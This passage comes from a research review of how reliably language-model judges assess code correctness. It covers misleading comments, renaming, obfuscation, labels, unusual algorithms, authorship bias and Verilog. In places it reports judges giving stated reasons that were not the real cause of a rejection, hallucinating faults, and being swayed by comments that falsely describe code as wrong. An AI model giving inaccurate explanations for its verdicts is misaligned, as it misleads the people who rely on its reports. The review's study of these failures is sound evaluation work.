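Comments had much larger effects than names or padding. When comments misdescribed the program, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs fell by 22 to 27 points, depending on the language. The average fall for the other judges ranged from 15 to 27 points. Comments that attributed the code to a novice lowered the rate by about 5 points for GPT-4o, 12 for Claude and 14 for GPT-4o mini, but barely changed it for Llama 70B. The words "correct code" cut Llama 70B's false rejection rate from 47.4% to 20.6%, but also cut its bug detection rate by about 20 points or more in every language.

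In one of the paper's examples, N people must travel through six cities by five kinds of transport, each with a limited capacity and one departure per minute. The smallest capacity determines how many groups the travellers form. A correct program finds that capacity, calculates the number of groups, subtracts 1, and adds 5 for the five journeys. A judge approved this program, but rejected it when the researchers added a novice comment, comments that misdescribed the code, or an unused factorial function. Each time, the judge's reason was that the program shouldn't subtract 1 and that the correct formula was the number of groups plus 4. The program already computes this, since subtracting 1 and adding 5 is the same as adding 4.

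Jin and Chen would probably classify an objection like this as a "logic error". It mentions neither the novice nor the stray function, though the judge had accepted the program without them. This supports the suspicion that a judge's stated reason for rejecting a program may not be the cause.

The size of the misdescription effect is hard to interpret, because the comments in this example describe another task and also describe the code as wrong. In one, the program uses the train's capacity "erroneously", and in another it "incorrectly assumes" something about the ships. All ten versions of the novice comments also warn of mistakes or unreliable results. So the experiment partly measures how far a judge believes an accusation, as Shahriar and colleagues' did when they told models that an earlier report had found a vulnerability. An honest but outdated comment, which programmers often leave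 behind when they change the code below it, might have a smaller effect.

### A stricter judge or a more confused one?

A judge might reject more correct programs because it has become stricter or because it can't follow the code. Suppose it gives every program a suspicion score and rejects those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the judge stricter, so it rejects more correct programs and more buggy ones. If the scores of correct and buggy programs move closer together, the judge gets worse at telling them apart at any cut-off, which is a loss of discrimination.

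Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make such decisions, has a measure of discrimination that ignores strictness:

$$d' = z(\text{share of correct programs accepted}) - z(\text{share of buggy programs accepted})$$

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge that accepts buggy programs as often as correct ones has a *d′* of 0. Moon and colleagues don't use this measure, but their percentages are enough to calculate it:

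| Judge and programs | Correct accepted | Buggy accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python, original | 79.7% | 36.5% | 1.18 |
| Eight unused functions | 89.3% | 53.4% | 1.16 |
| Random 24-letter names | 84.3% | 48.2% | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o, all five languages, original | 86.5% | 40.5% | 1.34 |
| Novice comment | 81.3% | 34.1% | 1.30 |
| Random 24-letter names | 86.2% | 45.0% | 1.22 |
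| One unused function | 82.1% | 39.4% | 1.19 |
| Misdescribing comments | 62.0% | 23.3% | 1.03 |

Eight unused functions made Gemini much more lenient but barely changed its ability to tell good programs from bad. The novice comment made GPT-4o stricter, also with almost no change in that ability. The misdescribing comments made GPT-4o far stricter and also worse at telling good programs from bad.

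Adding a single unused function is the only change in the table that made GPT-4o reject more correct programs while catching hardly any more bugs. The false rejection rate rose by 4.3 points and the bug detection rate by 1. A judge confused by the extra code would behave this way, though the effect is small. Chance can shift *d′* by 0.1 or more in the Gemini rows, which have only 200 programs of each kind, and by roughly half that in the GPT-4o rows. The fall from 1.34 to 1.03 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but Gemini's fall from 1.18 to 1.05 may be.

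The same calculation helps to explain why the judges' rejection rates differed so much on the original programs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini had *d′* values of 1.34, 1.23 and 1.22, although Claude rejected 34.0% of the correct programs and GPT-4o only 13.5%. Claude was about as good as GPT-4o at telling correct programs from buggy ones but applied a stricter threshold. The smallest Llama model was worse at telling them apart, with a *d′* of about 0.5. It accepted 21% of the correct programs and 10% of the buggy ones.

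Moon and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the judge write test cases before it judged, and most of the shifts survived.

### Labels such as "concise" and "non-canonical"

The changes above altered the program text, but Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed only a note in the prompt. The judges had to choose the better of two answers to the same problem, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed. In one condition, the note described the first answer as following "a standard expert handbook" and the second as taking "an alternative, non-canonical approach". In another, it described the first as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as concise. The notes were the same whichever answer was correct, so they gave no information about correctness.

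The table shows how often each judge picked the correct program on the 2,103 pairs from code-writing tasks. To save money, the researchers ran the GPT judge only with the correct program listed first.

| Position of the correct program | Note on the correct program | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 67.5% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| First | Follows the expert handbook | 71.7% | 78.1% | 84.2% |
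| First | Extended and detailed | 57.6% | 30.4% | 70.0% |
| Second | None | 75.4% | 44.3% | not run |
| Second | Alternative, non-canonical | 71.7% | 23.9% | not run |
| Second | Concise | 80.2% | 72.1% | not run |

A correct program labelled "non-canonical" lost votes from both Qwen judges. This is the only result in this group of studies where a judge was explicitly told that a working solution was unconventional, and it is consistent with the worry that judges penalize odd code. However, the rival program always had the handbook label at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the "non-canonical" label.

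Zhao and colleagues found that the label "concise" helped correct programs and the label "detailed" hurt them. This is compatible with Moon and colleagues' finding that longer programs won more approval, because Zhao and colleagues only described an answer as long, while Moon and colleagues actually made it longer. A judge can penalize the label "detailed" and still favor longer code. Neither result shows how a judge would treat a program that really is short.

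The labels had more influence when the judge was unsure. The handbook and non-canonical notes left Qwen3-4B's accuracy almost unchanged on pairs that were easy to tell apart (91.8% to 91.7%), but lowered it from 54.5% to 42.7% on the hard pairs from bug-fixing tasks. If unusual programs are hard to judge, labels like these could matter more for them than for ordinary ones.

These percentages aren't false rejection rates, because the judge had to choose between two answers and never had to call either one wrong. Another limit is that the two Qwen models were very small. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did worse than chance when the correct program came second, and a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave an answer in the required form on only about 44% of inputs.

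### Can models follow obfuscated code?

Obfuscation tools rely on a handful of standard tricks. Two have already appeared, since renaming variables and adding code that never matters are both common ways to hide what a program does. Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, illustrate two more. An opaque predicate is a condition that looks uncertain but always comes out the same way, so the branch behind it can hold junk. Control-flow flattening replaces the normal order of a program with a loop that looks up which step comes next. Here is the counting solution to the majority task after renaming and flattening:

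```python
def f(a):
    s, c, i = 0, {}, 0
    while True:
        if s == 0:
            s = 1 if i < len(a) else 3
        elif s == 1:
            c[a[i]] = c.get(a[i], 0) + 1
            s = 2
        elif s == 2:
            if 2 * c[a[i]] > len(a):
                return a[i]
            i += 1
            s = 0
        else:
            return None
```

The variable `s` holds the number of the next step. The function does the same thing as the original, but a reader has to trace `s` through the loop to see that.

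Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, tested whether models can still work out what code does after it is obfuscated. They took Java versions of two benchmarks, HumanEval-X (164 programs) and CruxEval-X (698 programs), and applied renaming, dead code, control-flow flattening and call indirection, which routes function calls through intermediate functions. They kept only obfuscated versions that behaved like the original when run. They then showed models a program with a claim about its result, such as that a vowel counter returns 3 for "ACEDY", and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the first attempt for four open models.

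| Model | HumanEval-X, original | HumanEval-X, obfuscated | CruxEval-X, original | CruxEval-X, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 83.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.6 | 85.3 | 92.1 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 90.3 | 80.2 | 91.6 | 81.1 |

Every model got worse, by 6 to 13 points. The researchers also tested the four tricks separately on Qwen2.5 7B. On HumanEval-X, renaming hurt by far the most, lowering the model's score from 76.5% to 40.2%, which is below what guessing should give if true and false claims were about equally common. Dead code lowered the score by 6 points, call indirection by 4 and flattening by 3. On CruxEval-X, dead code hurt most, lowering the score by 17 points, while flattening lowered it by 15, renaming by 9 and call indirection by 6.

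Names probably matter most where they reveal what the code computes, because a model may then answer without reading the code. In one of the paper's examples, a model saw a method called `binomialCoefficient` and used the textbook formula to work out the result. When the name was removed and junk code added, the model stepped through the program instead and still got the right answer.

Rong and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by adjusting the model's attention during generation to give more weight to the statements that connect the input to the output. With this adjustment, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.4% on the obfuscated HumanEval-X programs, slightly above its score on the originals. Listing the same parts of the code in the prompt generally worked less well. On 152 programs of 300 to 600 lines, the same model was already right only 36.0% of the time before obfuscation, and obfuscation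 lowered this only slightly, to 33.9%.

Other experiments on renaming have conflicting results. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), four small models correctly predicted the output of CruxEval programs 24% to 33% of the time. Renaming the variables raised these scores by 2 to 11 points. Unrolling the loops (writing out the repetitions one after another) lowered them by 17 to 25 points, and converting one kind of loop into another lowered them by 12 to 18.

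Renaming variables can also make stronger models less accurate. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the output of 99.2% of the original CruxEval programs but only about 76.4% after variables were renamed, and about the same after other rewrites that preserved behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro started from a similar score but dropped less. GPT-5.2's drop suggests that the original programs may have been in its training data, though the experiment wasn't designed to check this.

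Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*. They asked seven models to translate C++, Go, Java and JavaScript programs into Python, and ran the translations to check them. They used plain programs and versions obfuscated in five ways, one of which stripped out comments and whitespace. That produces something close to minified code, the compressed form in which websites send JavaScript to browsers. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the plain programs correctly and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder 30B did slightly better on obfuscated code (90.5%) than on plain code (88.3%). Among weaker models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B fell from 71.8% on plain code to 59.6% on obfuscated code, while a DeepSeek reasoning model rose from 53.9% to 67.2%.

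A capable model can often understand obfuscated code, but translation tests may overstate how well. The problems were well-known HumanEval exercises, and the source program came with the original task description when there was one. A model could therefore write a correct Python solution from the description and its memory of the benchmark, without following the obfuscated code closely. A judge can't take this shortcut, because it has to decide whether this particular program works.

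### Why confusion need not become rejection

The renaming experiments are the best available reason to doubt that judges automatically reject obfuscated code when models have trouble following it. Renaming lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 36 points when it had to say what HumanEval-X programs do, but the judges in Moon and colleagues' study accepted slightly more correct programs after a similar change. The models and programs were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

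A judge that can't follow a program still has to give a verdict, and its answer depends on which verdict it tends to favour. On the original contest programs, GPT-4o accepted 40% of the buggy submissions and the smallest Llama model 10%, so confusion would presumably push the two towards different verdicts. The specification also matters, because a judge that has read it knows what the program is meant to do and can assume that the code does it. Catching a bug takes more work, because the judge has to follow the code to the faulty step and notice that the result is wrong, which it failed to do with the renamed power-strip program. If this explanation is right, hard-to-read code should increase missed bugs more than false rejections, and the renaming averages show that pattern.

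Prompting the judge to find faults could reverse this, if the judge then treated code it can't interpret as faulty. Moon and colleagues used a neutral prompt, and nobody seems to have tested random names or flattened code with a fault-finding one.

Judges can detect unreadable code. In *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025), four models rated the readability of 60 samples of obfuscated JavaScript from 0 to 10. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.8 for the obfuscated code, and between 6.2 and 7.8 after a tool had cleaned it up. The models were not asked whether the programs were correct, and a low readability score might not affect that verdict.

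Only two of the four tricks that Rong and colleagues used, renaming and dead code, have been tested on correctness judges. Moon and colleagues tested both in a mild form. There seems to be no published test of judges on flattened, minified or deliberately shortened programs. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026) could supply the shortened programs. It asks models to solve problems in as few characters as possible and runs each answer against the test cases of the code.golf website. A judge could read the answers that pass alongside ordinary solutions to the same problems.

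## Do judges reject solutions that differ from the expected one?

A correct program can differ from the expected one in its algorithm as well as in surface features such as random names and unused functions. None of the studies discussed here reports false rejections by type of algorithm. The closest measurement comes from a study of Java code, in which GPT-4 rejected 47% of the correct methods written by people and, as estimated from the published figures, about 19% of those written by models. The two groups covered different tasks, so authorship may not be the cause of the difference.

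### Why a judge might reject an unfamiliar solution

A judge may compare the program with an expected solution. If the prompt doesn't supply one, the judge may rely on how it would have solved the task. It matches the program to that solution piece by piece, and a piece with no counterpart looks like a mistake. For the majority task from the first section, the expected solution counts how often each value occurs. A judge could object that the bitwise version doesn't do this, even though the specification doesn't ask for counting.

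Another possibility is self-preference, a tendency to favour text that the judge's own model family would produce. A language model assigns high probability to the names, layout and phrasing it would use itself. If the judge gives higher scores to familiar-looking code, code from people or unrelated models is at a disadvantage, even when every program uses the same algorithm.

The judge may also be unable to follow the program. To check the bitwise version by reading, it has to keep a tally for each bit and see why the most common bits combine to form the majority value. It can recognise the counting version and skip most of that work. A judge that loses track may vaguely claim a logic error, the complaint Jin and Chen found most often.

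Some prompts make rejection easier. *Coding Triangle* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to act as a contest judge, forbids it to run the code, and asks for a detailed analysis of "potential logical errors or omissions". The prompt's only worked example is a rejection for an off-by-one error.

### Human-written code in CoderEval

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* compared judges on code written by people and by models. It used tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions, each with a description, a human-written solution and a test suite. The researchers dropped 59 tasks because the human-written solution failed its own tests, and 27 more because an empty or dummy function passed the tests. That left 184 Java and 190 Python tasks.

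Eight models from about 2023 (three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, three of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) wrote solutions to these tasks. They then judged 2,686 functions in all: their own, one another's and the human-written ones. Each judge saw the task description, the function's signature and one candidate, but no reference solution. The results below are for the prompt that worked best, which asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

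GPT-4 was the best judge, but in Java it rejected 28% of the correct functions and accepted 50% of the buggy ones. In Python it rejected 54% of the correct functions and accepted 35% of the buggy ones.

To look for favouritism, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", subtracted the test result scored the same way, and averaged the differences. A positive average means the judge overrated the code. All the human-written functions had passed their tests, so their average is the negative of the false rejection rate. The researchers published the Java figures and found similar results for Python.

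| Judge | Correct human-written Java methods rejected | Average overrating of model-written Java methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72% | +0.09 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 47% | +0.28 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 42% | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 36% | +0.30 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 27% | +0.44 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 25% | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 24% | +0.54 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 22% | +0.51 |

All eight judges underrated human-written code and overrated model-written code. The difference was statistically significant for each, with a large effect size. The researchers suggested that human-written code may seem less natural to a model than model-written code.

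The large effect is weaker evidence than it looks. When code always passes, a judge's only possible error is to underrate it, and when code usually fails, most possible errors overrate it. A judge that flipped a coin for every program would score −0.50 on the human-written methods and +0.18 on the model-written ones, about 32% of which pass. That difference also counts as large by the study's effect-size measure, although coin flips don't depend on who wrote the code.

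A fairer comparison looks only at correct code, and the published figures allow an estimate. Over all 1,405 Java methods, GPT-4 overrated the code by about 0.18 on average. This equals the share of methods that were buggy but accepted, minus the share that were correct but rejected. If *p* is the share of methods that passed their tests, then

$$0.50\,(1-p) - 0.28\,p = 0.18$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.41, or roughly 575 methods. (The same calculation for the smallest DeepSeek judge gives 0.40.) GPT-4 rejected 28% of these, about 161. Some 86 of those were human-written, which leaves 75 rejections among about 391 correct model-written methods, or 19%. So a gap of about 28 points remains after the artefact is gone.

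Authorship may explain only part of the difference in results between human-written and model-written code. The human-written methods cover all 184 tasks, while the correct model-written ones come from tasks that these models could solve, which were probably easier. More than half of the Java tasks also depend on code outside the standard library that the judge couldn't see. The researchers found about the same overall accuracy when they left such tasks out, but they didn't compare human-written with model-written code in that check.

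There was little evidence that judges favor their own code over other models' code. Only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than that of the other models (+0.41, against +0.19 to +0.35), and the researchers classed the effect as negligible. Overrating mostly means accepting buggy code, so even this result is weak evidence about which correct programs a judge rejects. The comparison also can't detect a general preference for model-like code. All eight judges may share habits that human programmers don't have, in which case each would treat the others' code much like its own.

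The researchers also read a random sample of 15 wrong rejections and 15 wrong acceptances from each judge. Of the wrong rejections, 33% came from hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or complained that a requirement was missing when the code met it. Another 19% came from misreading a statement. Less common causes included helper code that the judge couldn't see, complaints about efficiency, and a few cases where the tests were wrong and the judge was right. Ambiguous requirements explained 27% of the wrong acceptances.

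Hallucination and misreading are what one would expect from a judge that has lost track of the code. But the sample gives the weakest judges as much weight as GPT-4, and the researchers had already found three of them useless for this task. The list of causes also omits unusual approaches, so a judge's objection to one would have been counted under another cause.

### Deliberately varied contest programs

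Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested much newer judges on a more varied set of programs. Their benchmark, USACO-Judge, has 900 C++ programs written by five human competitors and five language models for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. A third are correct, and the buggy ones range from near misses to programs that fail almost every test.

The selection favoured variety. For each problem and score range, the researchers removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in names, comments or spacing. They then measured how far apart the remaining programs were, using four signals:

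- overlap in short sequences of code
- overlap in syntax structure
- features such as data structures, recursion and loop depth
- running times on the individual tests.

They started with the fastest program and kept adding the one farthest from those already chosen, penalizing programs by authors already represented. Two programs with different algorithms would usually differ on several of these signals, so the method should keep unusual solutions that a random sample would miss.

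The table gives the share of correct programs that judges rejected when they could only read the code. Unless they rejected a program for a compile error, judges also had to write a program that generates an input on which it fails.

| Judge | Bronze and Silver problems | Gold, Platinum and Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 29.5% |
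| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48.9% | 75.4% |

On the easier problems, the best judges accepted nearly all the correct programs, even though the programs varied. This is evidence against the idea that strong judges routinely reject unexpected solutions. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5's false rejection rate rose sixfold. Harder problems may lead to more unusual algorithms, but their solutions are also harder to check, whatever the algorithm.

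Deng and colleagues don't break these rates down by algorithm or author, and they have no comparison set of ordinary solutions, so their results can't show how much more often, if at all, judges reject unconventional ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged programs in the benchmark, so someone could still compare how often each model rejects its own correct programs, the other's and the human competitors'.

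### "Different from the official answer" as a separate label

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 each write editorials, or explanations of how to solve a problem, for 11 contest problems. An expert with an international olympiad medal marked each editorial as correct or incorrect, and separately noted whether each correct one took the same approach as the official editorial. Gemini 3 Pro made the same judgments with access to the official editorial.

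The expert marked 15 of the 22 editorials correct. Gemini agreed with the expert on 18 of the 22, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.611. Given these figures, Gemini must have rejected three of the 15 correct editorials and accepted one of the seven incorrect ones. Three rejections are too few to tell whether Gemini was harder on unusual approaches.

The researchers also tagged each plan with the techniques it used. The tags matched the official ones for 13 of the 22 plans, but they were a poor guide to correctness. Both models' plans for one problem were correct even though their tags differed from the official ones, and a GPT-5 plan for another problem had the official tag but was wrong. A judge that assessed plans only by whether they used the expected technique would therefore reject some correct plans and accept some wrong ones. These results cover only plans written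 in prose, which a judge can assess without tracing code.

### When the tests mishandle unusual programs

Test suites sometimes mislabel programs, as the first section showed, and unusual programs are especially at risk. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how fast their code runs, reports that a review of the programs its checker had rejected led to 21 fixes in how it compared outputs and extracted code from responses. For example, the checker now accepts parallel programs that print independent lines in a different order from the reference.

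*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar case in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for testing judges. The task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least *x* places apart in a list. The more efficient solution kept its numbers in a sorted list from an outside library. The grader didn't have that library, so the program crashed and the benchmark labelled it the worse answer, which means a judge that chose it would be marked wrong. The other solution ran, but according to the audit it would be too slow for the problem's original site.

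Tests also pass odd programs that are wrong. One program in USACO-Judge passed all the official tests despite containing a useless loop that ran *c*² times for a group of *c* identical cows. Deng and colleagues had trained a judge that can run code, and it tested the program with all 200,000 cows in one group. The loop needed 40 billion steps, so the program timed out.

### Which algorithms do models expect?

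If judges compare programs with the solution they would have written, it matters which solutions models write. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) contains 7,623 contest problems, each with two correct human solutions in C++ chosen because they use different algorithms. In one example, the first solution simulates the process step by step with an array, while the second packs information into bits and jumps ahead in steps that double in size.

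They found the pairs by filtering about 1.6 million correct submissions with two automatic similarity measures, then having language models rate the most dissimilar pairs. Another model labelled each solution's general approach, technique and data structure. The two solutions take different approaches in 3,276 problems but have identical labels in 675, so the pairs vary in how different they are.

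The researchers asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 problems. They measured variety with a score that runs from 1, when all solutions are alike, to the number of solutions, when all differ. The human solutions averaged 14.27 and the most varied model 4.84. Models also tended to use whichever of the two algorithms was more popular among people, with a correlation of 0.695.

So a judge that compares a program with a solution it wrote itself would usually compare it with a popular algorithm. Models can sometimes produce less popular algorithms when prompted. Asking one model for a solution unlike its earlier ones raised the share of problems where it covered both human approaches from 28% to 61%. Asking for the less usual approach by name raised its use from 15.4% to only 34.7%. The experiments didn't measure rejection rates, because they used language models only to rate how similar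 two programs are, not to judge whether a program is correct.

### An experiment that would isolate the algorithm

To test whether an unusual algorithm causes false rejection, an experimenter would need four programs for each task: a correct common solution, a correct rare one, and a buggy version of each. One person or tool should rewrite all four with similar length, names and layout, because these also affect judges' verdicts. The bugs should be of the same kind and about equally hard to trigger. Because tests can be wrong about unusual programs, the experimenter should also compare each correct program's output with that of a simple brute-force solution on many small inputs. Each judge would then evaluate each program separately, several times, under a neutral prompt.

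None of the studies described here ran this experiment. The closest test was the CoderEval researchers' use of the rewrites mentioned in the previous section. For 332 functions that both GPT models had accepted, they made one version with an injected bug and another that behaved the same but was written differently, for example with another kind of loop. Each judge caught at least 88% of the injected bugs, but GPT-3.5 also rejected 46% of the harmless Java rewrites and 54% of the Python ones. However, the rewrites kept the same algorithm, and because the judges had already accepted every original function, any random variation in their verdicts would look like a response to the rewrite.

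DivAlgo could supply the pairs of correct programs, once someone had checked which program in each pair is rarer. If a judge gives the two programs different verdicts in about a quarter of the tasks, about 200 tasks would be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point gap in rejection rates 80% of the time.

A second set of versions, rewritten by the judge's own model family, would help to separate the three mechanisms:

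| Cause of the rejections | Correct rare program after its own family rewrites it | Buggy rare program |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an expected solution | Still rejected more often than the common one | Also rejected more often |
| Self-preference | Rejected less often | Rejected less often if its own family wrote it |
| Losing track of the code | Little change | Hard for the judge to tell from the correct rare program |

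When a judge rejects more of the correct but rare programs, its verdicts on the buggy programs show whether it is just stricter or can't follow the rare code.

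## Are judges worse in less common languages?

Verilog, a language for describing hardware, seems to be the only less common language with published false rejection rates. In November 2026, Mahmud tested twelve judges on it. Together they rejected correct code 325 times and missed 59 bugs, but the best judge rejected 2 of 114 correct modules. So an uncommon language doesn't always make a judge unreliable. Nobody has given the same judges the same tasks in a common language, so we don't yet know whether an uncommon one makes them worse.

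### What is different about reading Verilog

A Verilog module describes a circuit, not a list of steps. Three features make it hard to check by reading.

The first is clocked state. Most circuits store values in registers, which all update together on each tick of a clock signal. The lines `a <= b; b <= a;` swap two registers, because both read their inputs before either changes. In Python, `a = b` followed by `b = a` would leave the two variables equal. A circuit can also be wrong if it gives the right answer one tick late.

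Bit widths are the second. Every signal has a fixed number of bits, and a value that doesn't fit loses its top bits. One buggy module that Mahmud used assigned the state code 20 to a four-bit signal, which can hold at most 15. The circuit stored 4 instead, which was already the code for another state, and its output was wrong in 352 of 1,215 checks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini both missed this bug.

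Engineers test a module in a simulator, which steps through time and computes the value of every signal, while a testbench checks the outputs. The simulator's timing rules can differ from how the finished chip behaves.

### How Mahmud tested the judges

Each of the 114 designs has a specification, a correct module (the reference solution) and a buggy one. In 97 designs, one of the Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote the buggy module while attempting a task from VerilogEval, a public set of Verilog tasks. Engineers planted the bugs in the other 17, which come from a newer collection called ChipBench. Mahmud kept a pair only if the correct module passed its testbench in simulation and the buggy one failed. The modules are 6 to 134 lines long, and 80 of the designs use clocked state.

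The judges saw one module at a time and had no tools. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. The prompt slightly encouraged suspicion by including the sentence "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct." Shahriar and colleagues found that alarming instructions made models flag more safe code, so this sentence may have raised the false rejection rates.

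There were twelve judges but only eleven models, because Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested with and without extended thinking. The last column of the table gives the median length of responses with the right verdict, including any hidden reasoning, in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
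| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 477 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% | 555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 93 |
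| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 79 |

Eleven of the twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 30 of the 59 misses.

The seven judges that used more than 380 tokens per response rejected at most 15.8% of the correct modules, while the five that used fewer than 100 rejected at least 28.9%. GPT-5.4 ran without hidden reasoning, so its rate is a poor guide to how it would do with longer reasoning. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3% when the prompt told it to trace the circuit before giving a verdict, so much of GPT-4.1's trouble with Verilog can't have come from not knowing the language.

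### Why the judges rejected correct modules

Mahmud names three recurring causes: misapplied language rules, invented requirements, and refusal of legal but newer syntax. A breakdown of 86 false rejections by five of the judges shows roughly how common each cause is, though GPT-4.1 mini made 61 of the 86.

| Cause | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Misapplied rules or misread logic (bit widths, state codes, truth tables) | 38 |
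| Invented requirements (timing, resets) | 30 |
| Refusal of legal syntax, and similar strictness | 15 |
| Explanation contradicted the verdict | 3 |

The clearest example of a misapplied rule comes from a correct module that multiplies two four-bit numbers. It prepares shifted copies of one number, as in long multiplication:

```verilog
assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;
```

Here `mul_a` has four bits and `temp[i]` has eight. If `mul_a` is 11 (1011 in binary) and `i` is 3, the shifted copy should be 01011000, or 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with a stated confidence of 0.98, on the grounds that the shift would cut the result off at four bits. That would leave 1000, or 8. Verilog does cut off bits in some contexts, but in an assignment like this one it takes the width of the destination into account, so `mul_a` grows to eight bits before the shift and nothing is lost.

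The worked examples of the other two causes come from buggy modules, which the judge was right to reject but for which it gave a wrong reason. One is a circuit that detects a pattern in a stream of bits. Gemma 4 rejected it because the line that reports a match lacked a pipeline stage, an extra register that would delay the result by one clock cycle. The correct module has the same line, so the complaint was false. The real bug was that eight of the nine stored bits never shifted, so the circuit couldn't keep a record of the stream. Mahmud lists the correct version of this circuit among the modules that judges rejected over timing and similar requirements.

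In the other example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 objected that a module declared its output as `output reg z` and then set it with `assign`. Older versions of Verilog forbid this, but SystemVerilog, the language's successor, allows it, and the simulator compiled the module. Both judges overlooked the real bug, a reset that took effect immediately although the specification required it to wait for the clock. Judges rejected at least one correct module over the same kind of syntax. This objection would be justified in a project using an older version, and the instructions in Mahmud's prompt didn't specify which version applied.

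There are more cases like these two. Mahmud had other models check the judges' explanations for all 1,309 bugs that the judges caught. These models marked 50 explanations as resting on false technical claims, and a human check confirmed 48 of those.

### Six "buggy" modules that worked

Of the six working modules that Mahmud found among the buggy ones, three failed their testbenches because they contained explicit delays. An instruction such as `#10` makes the simulator wait before updating an output, but it doesn't change the logic of the circuit. The testbench clock switched every 5 picoseconds, so the right answer arrived too late to pass.

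The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. One copied its input to its output, using a block that the simulator runs only when an input changes. The output therefore had no value at time zero, and 2 of 100 checks failed. In the other two cases, the reference set its output to 0 before the first clock tick and the module didn't. The specification didn't mention a reset, so it gave no reason to set the output.

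The judges accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts. The three modules with delays came from a fine-tuned Qwen model, and they made it look as though most judges missed 30% to 50% of that model's bugs. After Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve judges missed none of its bugs.

If the six modules are correct, the remaining 13 verdicts were false rejections, a rate of 18%, though Mahmud doesn't discuss them this way. For the same six designs, the judges rejected the reference modules only 4 times in 72, or 6%. They therefore rejected correct code written in an unexpected way about 12 percentage points more often than the reference solution to the same task. This is one of the few matched measurements of the gap, but it rests on six tiny designs, and one or two of them could account for most of it. A judge could also reasonably object to a delay that the specification never asked for.

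The labels also contained an error in the other direction. All twelve judges were right to reject one module that Mahmud had labelled correct. The truth table in its specification has a 1 where the reference module outputs 0, and the testbench did not detect the mismatch. Excluding this module reduces the false rejections from 325 to 313 and leaves Claude Haiku 5.5 with one false rejection in 113. Mahmud had already dropped 17 of the 89 candidate ChipBench tasks because their specifications contradicted their reference solutions. Without that filter, the judges would probably have looked much worse than they were.

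### Real bugs and planted bugs

Researchers often plant a bug by changing one operator in a correct program, because it is quick and they know exactly what is wrong. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud compared a planted bug with a real one written by a model. The twelve judges missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Ten of the judges missed more real bugs than planted ones.

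Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible part of the code, such as a flipped comparison, while a model's own bug is in code that looks right. Some planted bugs are harder to see than others. In a slightly larger set of 50 designs, the judges missed 6 of 120 bugs that swapped the branches of a conditional, but none of the 132 that swapped logical operators.

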